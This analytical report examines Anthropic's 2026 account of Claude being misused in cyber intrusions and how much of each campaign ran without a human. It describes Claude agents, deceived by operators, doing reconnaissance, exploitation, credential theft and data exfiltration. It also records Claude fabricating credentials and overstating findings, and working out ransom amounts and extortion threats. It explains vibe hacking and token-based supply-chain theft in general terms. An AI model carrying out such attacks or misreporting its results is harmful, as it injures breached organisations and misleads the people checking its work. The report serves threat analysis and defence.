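# How much of the Claude-run cyberattacks in Anthropic's September 2026 report ran without a human operator

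## The report and the terms needed to read it

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a long report on how people had tried to use those models for harm. The seven areas it covers are cyber operations, covert political influence, surveillance, fraud, biological research open to misuse, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The cyber part describes groups that used Claude to break into organisations' computer systems and copy their data. Criminals and spies have used software to do this for decades. The newer claim, which Reuters attributed to Anthropic in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), is that people in such attacks often supervised and no longer worked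 hands-on. To test that claim against any one campaign, a reader has to know who decided what to do and who did it at each step, and needs some terms to describe those roles.

### What Anthropic published

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse of Claude, issued earlier reports in March, August and November 2025. The September 2026 report covers activity that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Disrupting a campaign here mainly means banning the accounts behind it. Anthropic says it also strengthened its safeguards after each case and, where appropriate, shared what it had learned with authorities and other companies. Each of the five groups introduced below took data from at least one organisation before the team disrupted it.

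Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel activity it had found. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written by three Anthropic staff, gives some idea of more ordinary cases. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use, at 574 accounts or 69%, was preparing tools for an attack, and nearly all of those users were writing malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used a model to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The sample isn't random, because it includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, and over the year the mix had begun to shift from writing tools towards work on live targets. Even so, the September cases differ so much from these accounts that treating them as typical would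 overstate how much of the work AI does in AI-assisted crime in 2026.

The operators in the cyber cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic also has two stronger models: Fable, the most capable one it offers to the general public, and Mythos, which it keeps from general release. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on either, and points to safeguards that greatly reduce what they can do in harmful cyber work. The only case in the report that involved a model of this stronger class was one of distillation. The five campaigns therefore show what attackers managed with models below Anthropic's best, and set no upper limit on what an attacker could do with a stronger model and weaker safeguards.

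### How a model comes to act on a network

A chatbot takes in text and returns text. If someone asks it for a program, they have to run the program themselves and paste any error message back into the chat. An agent is an AI model that has a goal and a set of tools and takes a series of actions by itself, so it can do most of this work without the person. Hannah Moran of Anthropic gave a shorter definition at a company conference, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded: "Agents are models using tools in a loop".

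A tool is any program the model can call on, such as a file search, a text editor or a web browser. The most powerful is the terminal, the window in which a user types commands to a computer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to the company's coding agent, illustrates the loop with a request to repair a program that fails its tests. The agent runs the tests and reads the error output. It finds the relevant files without being told which to open, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. If the tests still fail, the model reads the new error output and tries something else. It can take dozens of actions in a row this way.

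This loop can also act on computers other than the user's own. Ordinary terminal commands send requests to other computers, for instance to download an update, so an agent that runs such commands and reads the replies is already acting on a network. In an attack, a person sets a goal, the model writes and runs code, the remote system's reply comes back as text, and the model uses that reply to write its next attempt. Agents use the same loop to repair programs in an office, but an attack has a different goal and lacks the consent of the remote system's owner.

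The software that gives the model its tools and returns their results is called a "harness" or "scaffolding" in this literature. It also determines how often the model needs a person's approval. A user of Claude Code can require approval before every file edit and command, or have an automatic check screen its actions instead, and can interrupt it at any time. A statement that Claude ran a command therefore doesn't show whether a person approved it first.

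Each Claude Code session starts with no record of earlier conversations, but the agent can save notes to files, and users can store standing instructions there. One kind of stored instruction is a skill, a written procedure for a recurring task that the agent loads when the task comes up. A person can thus write down a decision once and leave an agent to apply it many times, which makes it hard to say whether a campaign run this way still has a person in charge.

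### Subagents and multi-agent frameworks

An agent's working memory, called the context window, is limited, and a long job fills it up. A lead agent can therefore give parts of the job to other agents, called subagents, which report back to it. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* says that each subagent starts with an empty context window, does its part and returns only the result. Several subagents can work at once, but they cannot communicate with one another, so everything they learn passes through the lead agent. Claude Code often starts subagents without a request from the user.

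A multi-agent framework is software that divides a task among several agents, runs them and collects their results. According to a description that Willison quotes, Anthropic's research feature has one agent plan an investigation and then create others to search for information at the same time. A framework can also start without a conversation. Anthropic publishes the loop behind Claude Code as a package that programmers can build into their own software, with control over the agent's tools, permissions and spending. Such a program can start an agent on a timer while its owner is asleep. There are also frameworks made for offensive work, which Anthropic says anyone can download.

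It is tempting to treat the number of agents as a measure of autonomy. It isn't one. Thirty subagents may all stop and wait for the same person to read their results, while one agent with a clear goal may work through the night. More agents make a campaign faster and broader. How much of it runs without a person depends on where the operator has to step in, the operator being the person or people who run the campaign. (Anthropic mostly writes "actor".)

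### The stages of an intrusion

Specialists describe a break-in as a series of stages, often called a "kill chain". MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the standard catalogue of attackers' methods, a public database called ATT&CK. It sorts the methods by the attacker's aim, and its October 2026 version (MITRE's *Updates*, 2026) has fifteen aims for attacks on organisations. Six broader stages are enough to follow the five campaigns.

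First, somebody chooses targets. A spy service may want a particular ministry, while a thief may want any shop that stores payment cards, or any organisation with a weak spot. In that case, the thief searches for weak spots first and chooses victims partly based on what turns up.

Reconnaissance is finding out what systems a target has and where they may be weak. An attacker can do some of this from public sources, such as staff lists and company websites, and some by sending requests to the target's servers and recording what responds. The result is a long list that a person or a program has to sort.

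Exploitation is using a weakness or a stolen credential to get into a system. The weakness is usually a mistake in software, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. A mistake that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. An attacker with a stolen credential can log in as its owner without using an exploit.

The first machine an intruder reaches seldom holds what they came for, so they next move through the network, which MITRE calls lateral movement. They look around, find more passwords, gain wider permissions and move on to the next machine. This stage calls for judgement on the spot because networks differ, and a plan that worked on one may fail on another. Intruders also tend to leave themselves a way back in. If the victim is a software provider, the intruder may also be able to reach its downstream customers,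 the organisations that use the provider and whose data is accessible through it.

Exfiltration is copying data out of a victim's systems. The victim still has its data, so it may not notice the theft for some time. In the last stage, the attackers use what they have taken. Spy services read it, criminals sell it or demand money for not publishing it (extortion), and hacktivists, who break into systems for a political cause, may publish it.

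MITRE's fifteen aims begin with reconnaissance and end with "impact", which means manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data. They don't include choosing a victim or selling the proceeds. That makes sense for defenders, who can only watch their own networks. But an account of what people did would be seriously incomplete without those two steps, because they consist largely of decisions about motive and money. Attackers also don't always pursue the aims in order. *MITRE ATT&CK*, a glossary entry from the training company CyberDefenders, describes attackers as looping, skipping and repeating, and calls the sequence a reading aid.

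### API keys and access tokens

Two kinds of credential appear in nearly every campaign, and one is the API key. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program request a service from another. A company that wants Claude inside its own product sends requests to Anthropic's API, and each request includes an API key, a secret string that lets software use a service, such as an AI model, at the key owner's expense. Anthropic can tell from the key which customer to bill, but not who is using it. A thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run an attack on the owner's account, which leaves the owner with the bill and under suspicion. Anthropic stresses that the thieves it describes took keys from its customers and did not break into Anthropic's own systems.

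An access token is a digital pass that lets its holder use an account without the password. The law firm Goodwin (2025) gives the example of an employee who logs in to Microsoft 365 with a password and a second check, such as a code on a phone. The system then issues a token that lets the employee open other connected applications without repeating the check. Anyone who copies the token can skip the check too. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, gives recommendations to government agencies and cloud companies on this problem.

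Keys and tokens matter for autonomy because they are strings of text that an agent can find in a file and present to a service within the same run. But an attacker usually has to trick a person into giving up a code sent to their phone.

### The five campaigns

Anthropic labels each group that it has seen abusing AI with a GTG number, short for Generative Threat Group. Five of these groups ran the campaigns in question:

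- GTG-50014 consists of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. Anthropic gives no total for its targets, but break-ins at software providers exposed about 200 downstream customers in one case and thousands in another.
- GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking, financially motivated actor that attacked about thirty AI companies, after earlier intrusions at hotel-booking and financial technology platforms.
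- GTG-50029 is a lone French-speaking hacktivist with 42 known targets, among them European political parties, media and think tanks.
- GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation with more than 20 target organisations, many of them in the Ukrainian government and military.
- GTG-10007 is a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who carried out espionage against roughly fifty organisations.

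The cyber part also covers a sixth group, GTG-50021, which sold fake access to Claude to people looking for a discount and stole their login details. Unlike the other five, this group carried out no AI-run break-ins.

The target counts are easy to misread. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's figure also includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance, some of which may never have been breached.

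## How to judge how much of an attack ran without a person

Before September 2026, Anthropic had tried twice to convey how much of an attack its model carried out, first in words and then with a percentage. The wording changed within three months. The percentage became famous, but people have quoted it as a share of several different things. Readers can't use either to compare campaigns, but the flaws in both suggest what a better method has to record.

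### Two campaigns from 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an extortion campaign by a criminal operator the company labels GTG-2002. The operator used Claude Code to target at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped during live break-ins, and extracted and sorted the victims' data. The operator then threatened to publish the data and demanded payments, mostly between $75,000 and $500,000.

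The operator had written a file of standing instructions, but Anthropic calls it only a guide and says that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as how to get into a network, which data to take and how to word the threats. Claude also analysed the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand.

Three months later the same company wrote of this case that people had remained "very much in the loop directing operations". Both descriptions can be true, because a person can direct a campaign all day and still leave the size of the ransom to a model. But anyone who read only one description would badly misjudge how autonomous GTG-2002 was.

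The later description comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a full report on another group, GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but only a handful of the break-ins succeeded. The operators built a multi-agent framework around Claude Code and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. After a person entered a target, Claude subagents did reconnaissance, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords, moved through the network and sorted what they found.

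Anthropic wrote in its web announcement of the same title that AI performed "80-90% of the campaign" and that people had to step in only at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". A decision point is a moment when a person must choose or approve something before the campaign continues. Anthropic doesn't list these points, but the full report mentions five kinds. People chose the target, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials, cleared access to especially sensitive systems, and decided which data to take and keep.

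The figure of four to six decisions is "per hacking campaign". In the full report, a campaign begins when an operator enters a target, so the figure seems to apply to each target separately. If all thirty or so attacks had run to the end, people would have made roughly 120 to 180 such decisions. Most of the attacks failed, some presumably before the later approvals, so the real number was lower, but still well above six. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, mentions the thirty targets and "only four to six decision points" in one sentence but omits "per campaign", which makes the operators look almost absent.

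### What the 80–90% is a percentage of

Sources differ on what the 80–90% is a share of. In the full report, it is a share of "all tactical work", and people account for 10–20% of "total effort". Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what AI models can do, gave two more versions when he testified to Congress in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). His spoken statement refers to work "that previously required humans to do". His written statement refers to campaign tasks, and adds that in the remaining 10–20% people reviewed Claude's outputs and directed the models. By April 2026, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, was describing the figure as a share of actions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a share of the "effort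 involved in an intrusion".

A share of tactical work, a share of effort and a share of tasks are different measures. Tactical work excludes strategy by definition, so AI could do 90% of it while people made every strategic choice. Effort might mean hours. A share of tasks depends on where one task stops and the next begins, which nobody has defined.

Anthropic says it based the estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. These all measure activity, so the estimate most naturally means that AI carried out 80–90% of the actions. The full report doesn't include a count of the actions or a rule for counting them.

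Two worked examples in it show how much the choice of unit matters. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and using it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, against five to twenty minutes for the operator. If the short times belong together and the long times belong together, the person contributed about 3–5% of the working time. Measured in hours, then, AI's share in these examples comes out at 95% or more, which is above Anthropic's own headline figure. (They are illustrations and needn't be typical.)

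Anthropic first announced that the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The correction is large, and it matters because Anthropic treats the speed as proof that the model was working autonomously. Several requests a second is still too fast for a person at a keyboard. But ordinary scanning software is fast too, so speed can establish that a machine carried out the steps, but not who decided that it should.

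### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Much of the criticism in November 2025 was about evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces such as network addresses that let other defenders look for the same intruder. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. An offensive security specialist who goes by djnn complained, in a post quoted by The Stack, that Anthropic hadn't named the tools and that outsiders could verify very little. Klein replied in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it, and didn't want to give them to the public.

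That is a fair complaint about a threat report, and the reply answers only part of it. Indicators wouldn't have helped much with the question of autonomy, though, because a network address can confirm an intrusion but can't show whether a person approved it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. The percentage could be accurate even if he is right about the motive.

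Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, where the model had hallucinated or "how often humans had to intervene". None of this can be worked out from the 80–90% figure.

The percentage also seems to leave out a good deal of human work. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had to do it. They also had to connect Claude to outside security tools. Once the framework existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button. It would be odd to count this preparation against every later attack, but leaving it out altogether is worse because it hides how much skill the group needed before any agent could run. Klein said the campaign had done work that would have taken a team of about ten,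 but it still needed a human operator and was therefore "not fully automatic". IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from a policy think tank, uses the term "semi-autonomous".

According to the full report, Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Operators had to check everything it claimed, and Graham told Congress that this limited how effective the operation was. A count of four to six approvals leaves out this checking. False leads also raise AI's share of the actions, since an attempt to log in with an invented password counts as an action.

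The approvals could be very brief. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, a summary of the dispute, relays examples from the Wall Street Journal: "yes, continue", "don't continue", and a remark that something didn't look right, after which the operator asked Claude if it was sure. The last is a check on Claude's work. Someone typing "yes, continue" may also be deciding to break into a company, even though the reply takes only a second.

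Anthropic called the invented results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a breach that an AI agent system had carried out from start to finish, as *BlueSTAR* recounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is therefore out of date on this point, since in February 2026 it reported no known end-to-end AI attack in the real world.

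### Why a share of actions can't settle it

Suppose AI carries out 900 of the 1,000 actions in a campaign and a person carries out the other 100. Five of the person's actions are the consequential choices: which company to attack, whether to break in, whether to use the stolen passwords, which data to take, and whether to sell it. AI has then carried out 90% of the actions without making any of the consequential choices.

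If the AI made those five choices instead and nothing else changed, its share of the actions would rise only from 90% to 90.5%, but its share of the choices would go from zero to 100%. Anyone who looked only at actions would think these two very different campaigns were nearly identical. If the person kept the choices and the AI wasted another 1,000 actions on passwords it had invented, its share of the actions would rise to 95%, but the attack would be no more autonomous.

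Ordinary use of Claude Code has the same split. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. These sessions weren't attacks, so the finding applies to attacks only by analogy. Still, a high share of AI actions may not mean that the operator was idle or unskilled, since an expert may need to type very little.

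Counting decisions is also difficult, because the result depends on which ones are included. An agent inside a network constantly decides which machine to look at next and which password to try on it. In a second look at GTG-1002 in June 2026, Guru and colleagues describe Claude choosing what to probe next without waiting for the operator and adapting when it met systems it hadn't expected. AI made nearly all the decisions if choices like these count, but counting only the consequential ones requires someone to judge which those are. A percentage of decisions would be open to the same dispute as the 80–90% figure, so it is better to name the decisions and ask whether a person or the AI made each one.

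### Anthropic's range of autonomy

The September 2026 report partly addresses this by describing a range of ways in which the operators used AI. At the low end, they used Claude as a conversational engineering assistant to help write malicious software, fake login pages and surveillance tools. Further along the range, Claude ran commands in victims' networks, collected credentials and took data, while a person made each targeting decision. Anthropic's example is the Russian espionage group GTG-20006.

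The most autonomous operations ran with minimal human input or supervision. Multi-agent frameworks carried out reconnaissance, exploitation and theft against several victims in parallel, for hours or days at a time. Anthropic puts the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, the extortionist who attacked AI companies and the French-speaking hacktivist in this group. It also found scheduled jobs that ran with nobody involved. The Chinese-speaking group's agents collected material this way, and GTG-20006's jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage.

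GTG-20006 appears both in the middle of the range and at the far end because the same group can pick each victim by hand and leave token renewal to a timer. The range sorts individual tasks, so it is a poor way to rank whole groups.

One of Anthropic's two caveats is that people have kept the decisions that matter most to them, and are "still heavily involved" in choosing targets, making money from what they find and reviewing results. This is a generalisation about several unconnected groups, and "heavily involved" is weaker than "in charge". Operators can delegate part of even these decisions, as in GTG-2002, where Claude worked out the ransom.

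The other caveat is that an attack's autonomy doesn't measure its harm. Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, which can make more victims worth attacking, but the damage depends on many other things. Several of the most serious compromises in the report came from operations in which a person directed every step. Meanwhile, the Chinese-speaking group's scheduled agents ran with no person in the loop and gathered publicly accessible material such as military publications and contract postings. What the attackers took and from whom is a better guide to how bad a campaign was.

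### The scorecard

MITRE's catalogue of attack methods can't be used to grade autonomy. Guru and colleagues point out that it has no entries for an agent that runs a whole chain of attack stages or changes course without human intervention. GTG-1002 used 30 of the catalogue's techniques, about as many as dozens of groups that Anthropic rates as medium risk, but Anthropic gave GTG-1002 a risk score of 100 out of 100.

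The scorecard used here asks six questions of every campaign. Who chose the targets? Who did the reconnaissance? Who got in, which includes moving on through the network? Who took the data? Who reviewed the results? Who used or sold them? Each answer gets one of these grades:

- **Person:** someone did the work or made the choice, perhaps with advice from a model.
- **AI directed step by step:** a model carried out the actions, and a person chose each of them or nearly so.
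- **AI given a goal:** a person set the aim, and the agent chose the actions.
- **AI on a schedule:** the work started at set times, with nobody there to start it.
- **Not stated:** the published account gives no sufficient basis for an answer.

The grades aren't a strict ranking, so it makes no sense to turn them into points and add them up. A scheduled job may do one narrow thing every night, while an agent with a goal makes hundreds of choices in an afternoon.

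A grade describes the work between decision points. Any approval by a person is noted next to the grade, along with the length of any unattended run (a stretch of work that agents do with no human input) if the source gives it. A step whose parts ran differently gets two grades. Preparation, such as building a framework, goes in a separate note. A grade must be based on a description of the step itself. Phrases such as "largely autonomous" or a large number of agents aren't enough, and if the source has nothing better, the grade is "not stated".

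The table applies this to GTG-1002, using Anthropic's full report for everything except the grade for the final download, which comes from Guru and colleagues.

| Question | Grade | Where a person came in |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets? | Person | Operators entered the organisations to attack |
| Who did the reconnaissance? | AI given a goal | An operator reviewed the findings before the break-in |
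| Who got in? | AI given a goal | Operators approved the break-in, the use of stolen credentials and access to especially sensitive systems |
| Who took the data? | AI given a goal (finding and extracting); AI directed step by step (final download) | Operators settled what to take and keep |
| Who reviewed the results? | AI given a goal (first sorting); person (final review) | Operators had to check for invented or overstated results |
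| Who used or sold them? | Not stated | Operators apparently passed access on to other teams |

The first grade holds as long as "target" means an organisation. Inside a network, Claude chose which of the machines it discovered to attack, but that choice belongs under "getting in".

The accounts of reconnaissance differ a little. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude listed the systems it had found and then waited for a person before testing them. In the full report's example, Claude goes straight from finding systems to writing an exploit and checking that it works, and only then asks for approval. A person approved the break-in in both versions, but in the second that person stepped in much later and only had to approve a finished exploit that came with a recommendation.

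The fourth answer needs two grades because Anthropic's accounts changed. In November 2025 the company listed downloading a database among Claude's autonomous actions and said the operator approved the final selection. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues wrote that a person had directed the final extraction, the copying of the data to the attackers' own machine, which they take as a sign that the operator kept control of the consequential decisions. The grade for this step is based on the later account because it is more specific.

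On the last question, Anthropic found evidence that the group handed its access to additional teams for longer operations. Nobody has published what those teams did with the access or who ultimately read the stolen data. The answer is therefore "not stated", even though it would be natural to assume that intelligence officers read the data.

The framework, which people built, belongs in the note on preparation. The unattended runs in Anthropic's two examples lasted up to about six hours. That is a long time for a defender, but far short of a whole campaign running without a person.

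Anthropic describes GTG-2002 as the less autonomous of the two campaigns, and its operator was certainly more involved in the break-ins. But GTG-2002 went further on the sixth question. Claude analysed the stolen accounts, set the ransom and wrote the threats, which is at least partly "AI given a goal". GTG-1002 has no grade for that stage. Anthropic doesn't state who dealt with the victims afterwards, or who collected any money.

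## Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates: data theft through software providers (GTG-50014)

No single grade for autonomy fits GTG-50014, because Anthropic uses the label for several clusters, meaning sets of accounts, tools and break-ins that seem to belong together. Anthropic suspects that the people behind them are affiliates of ShinyHunters. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of a large theft. In another, Claude mostly helped an attacker understand a software provider's systems and build tools.

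### One name, several clusters

MITRE's ATT&CK entry *ShinyHunters* (2026) describes a criminal collective, active since at least 2019, that gathers login details and personal information for resale or extortion. It has ties to The Com, a looser criminal community that has also included Scattered Spider and LAPSUS$. *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*, a history published by the security company Sekoia in October 2026, describes ShinyHunters as a brand that distinct clusters now share. That would explain how the name has survived years of arrests. The Jerusalem Post's *FBI arrests another hacker connected to ShinyHunters, Patel says* reports the third publicly announced arrest since late September 2026, after a breach exposed data on the FBI's own employees.

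Anthropic counts the affiliates it found as one operation because their methods and aims match, though each uses its own tools and workflow. They collect exposed credentials, test them, and use one that works to get further into the victim's systems and copy customer data. They also create new credentials to keep their access after a password reset. Then they sell the data or demand money.

This is decent evidence of a common business model but weaker evidence that anyone coordinates the clusters, since thieves copy methods that work and a shared brand gives them a reason to look alike. Whether anyone does hardly matters for judging autonomy, because even affiliates who answer to one leader may differ in how much of the work they leave to agents.

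Anthropic nevertheless places GTG-50014 as a whole at the most autonomous end of its range, but elsewhere describes it as a crew that harvests credentials from mobile apps. These descriptions seem to fit different clusters. The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) gives the GTG number to a single French-speaking operator, the one who searched the apps, and lists another affiliate without a number. Anyone who combined that article with Anthropic's range would conclude that the French speaker ran the most autonomous attacks, which nobody has shown.

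### A search through 1.8 million apps

The French speaker, who goes by frkoo among other names, set ten rented servers to download Android apps from several app stores. (Anthropic found no connection between frkoo and GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist.) The servers collected 1.8 million different apps, unpacked them and searched the code for secrets, such as API keys, that developers had left inside. Secrets that passed a check went straight to a group on the messaging app Telegram, sorted into more than 100 source types. A second pipeline brought in stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where companies keep their code. Anthropic says these two pipelines supplied the credentials for most of the confirmed breaches linked to frkoo.

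As Anthropic describes it, the tool that examined the 1.8 million apps was a conventional scanning program. Examining that many apps required automation, but not an AI agent, and Anthropic doesn't mention one reading the code or deciding what to keep. Claude may well have helped write the pipeline, but that would be preparation, and it would leave open how much AI did once the servers were running. The scorecard has no grade for conventional software, and grading this "AI on a schedule" would credit AI with work that a much simpler program can do.

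The pipeline changed how frkoo found victims. It searched every app within reach, so developers' mistakes determined which organisations were open to attack, whereas a spy starts with a target such as a ministry and looks for a way in. Someone then had to pick which of the working credentials to use, unless an agent did that too. Anthropic doesn't describe that choice, although it determined which of the exposed organisations became victims.

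### Thirty-four hours and about 200 customers

Another affiliate specialised in supply-chain theft, which means breaking into one company to reach its customers' data. It broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers.

It then copied the session store, where the software keeps records of logged-in users. The copy contained more than 2,100 sets of tokens for Azure AD, a Microsoft service that manages organisations' logins. The tokens belonged to more than 40 corporate tenants (a tenant is one organisation's area within the service). This took about 34 hours, and Anthropic writes that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work".

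Collecting 2,100 token sets in 34 hours works out to about 62 an hour, or roughly one a minute. Data is usually copied from a database in bulk, so most of the sets may have arrived in a short burst, with the remaining hours spent reaching the database or sorting the data. The average therefore doesn't mean that an agent broke into a new account every minute, and it doesn't show how many organisations the affiliate entered. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone used the tokens, or whether the 40 tenants were among the 200 customers.

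The 34 hours most naturally refer to the token theft alone, and both CyberScoop and Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, read them that way. That would exclude the original break-in at the provider, any preparation, whatever the affiliate did with the data afterwards, and possibly the copying of the 200 customers' data. Anthropic doesn't say the agents ran unattended for those 34 hours. An operator could have checked in every few hours and redirected them without making the published description inaccurate.

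"Nearly all of the work" is less clear. CyberScoop quotes the phrase as describing the token theft, while Shao applies it to the data of the 200 customers. Anthropic's wording allows either reading, or both. Like the 80–90% figure from 2025, the phrase describes a share of something undefined, so it doesn't show whether an agent or the operator decided to go after the session store. That was probably the most consequential choice in the theft, since it turned a breach at one provider into possible access to more than 40 other organisations. If an agent found the store and identified it as valuable, the attack was much more autonomous than if the operator had sent the agent to fetch it.

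The length of the run doesn't help much. In June 2026 attackers used tokens from Klue, a market intelligence provider, to copy its customers' sales records. Vectra AI's *ShinyHunters isn't a group. It's a pattern* describes scripts that made about 1,000 requests every 15 minutes for 24 hours, which comes to roughly 96,000. A script with a valid token can do that without an agent to make decisions along the way. (The incident also shows how tangled the names are. ShinyHunters claimed it, Vectra AI calls the cluster behind it Icarus, and Microsoft calls the attacker Storm-3138.)

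The number of customers isn't good evidence of AI either. In August 2025 attackers stole tokens from Salesloft, whose sales chatbot connects to its customers' other systems. Google warned that these included tokens for hundreds of online services that customers can connect to Salesloft, including Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft Azure (Krebs on Security, 2025). According to *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025), the group said it took those records from 760 companies. Sekoia warns that the group's figures have repeatedly exceeded what victims later confirmed, but even a third of 760 would be more than 200 companies.

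Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) covers the Salesloft theft and two later ones of the same kind, and does not describe AI playing a part in any of them. Software providers were already valuable targets before agents could do the work, because one provider holds credentials for so many other companies. In the GTG-50014 case, the agents supplied labour for an existing kind of theft.

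### Thousands of customers, with Claude as a helper

The breach that affected the most organisations seems to have involved less autonomy, as Anthropic's account of it doesn't describe agents pursuing a goal for hours by themselves. The attacker got into another software provider through a flaw in a web application, gained wider permissions and took data from thousands of downstream customers. Anthropic says that Claude sped up the reconnaissance and helped the attacker understand the provider's programming interfaces, create powerful access tokens, and build tools for copying many customers' data at once.

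Perhaps they did and Anthropic left it out. But the contrast with the 200 customers makes sense even if they didn't. Once somebody has permission to act on all of a provider's customers and a tool that exports one customer's data, going from 200 to several thousand takes little extra judgement. The size of the theft then depends mainly on how many customers the provider has.

Anthropic calls this attacker only "the actor", so it may be the same affiliate that took the Azure AD tokens. If so, one attacker used AI in two quite different ways, and even a grade for each affiliate would be too coarse.

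The same passage describes the fastest break-ins. One went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. That control allows someone to open, change or delete nearly everything the company keeps on its rented servers. In a breach at a business software company, the attacker went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

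Anthropic presents both cases as examples of speed, and doesn't say which steps Claude carried out or whether a person approved them. Agents may have done most of the work in three hours, but a skilled intruder with a powerful token and some luck could probably have done it as quickly, so neither case supports a grade.

Anthropic doesn't tie several other serious breaches to a particular cluster:

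- At a technology provider, the operators copied more than a terabyte of data, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records.
- At an airline, they got into systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic doesn't say how many they copied.
- At an energy company, they claimed to be able to control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. This is only a claim, and the FBI's *ShinyHunters* (2026), a public warning about the group, mentions that such criminals often exaggerate.
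- With an AI key stolen from a victim, they ran attacks for about three weeks, in which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit.

Some of these may have done more damage than the token theft, but Anthropic doesn't describe step by step what AI did in any of them.

### Vibe hacking

Anthropic uses the term "vibe hacking" for what the operators typically did with Claude during a break-in. The name echoes "vibe coding", in which someone describes the program they want and a model writes the code. A vibe hacker gives an agent a general goal, such as using a credential for some organisation or retrieving data from a wide range of targets. The agent figures out the environment and runs its usual loop until the task is done, giving the operator summaries. Very often the operator may not understand the system the agent is working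 in or know where its valuable data is.

The operator's lack of knowledge matters a great deal for autonomy. In GTG-1002, operators reviewed an exploit before approving its use, but such a review is a meaningful check only if the reviewer can judge what they are approving. Someone who can't tell a customer database from a test copy can still stop the agent, but has little basis for choosing between its suggestions. An attack could therefore include many human approvals and still leave nearly all the substantive choices to the agent.

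The operator chooses the goal, which can be narrow or broad. With a narrow goal, such as "Get the customer records from this company," the agent decides how to do it. A broad goal, such as "See what these credentials can open," doesn't name a victim, so the agent also does part of the targeting. Anthropic's two examples cover both kinds, but it doesn't report which kind of goal led to which breach.

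The accounts also differ slightly on what happened when an attempt failed. Anthropic writes that the operators let the AI continue until it had completed the task, while in Shao's account they told Claude to keep trying other tactics. The two are consistent if that was part of the original instruction. But if an operator had to give it after each failure, each failure required a human decision, and the runs were shorter than they sound.

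Vibe hacking supports Anthropic's argument that an attacker now needs less skill. frkoo is a fair example, having left a server address and several passwords exposed, which one would not expect of a careful professional. But "vibe hacking" is a generalisation about clusters that worked differently, and Anthropic says only that their use of AI "often resembles" it.

### Phone calls, ransoms and sales

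Anthropic lists phone deception among the ways the operators got into companies, but doesn't say who made the calls. Microsoft found that in campaigns that began in mid-2025 and used methods associated with ShinyHunters, callers posed as IT support and guided employees through approving a malicious application. Büyükkaya, writing for the security firm EclecticIQ, judged it very likely that ShinyHunters relies on members of Scattered Spider and The Com for such calls.

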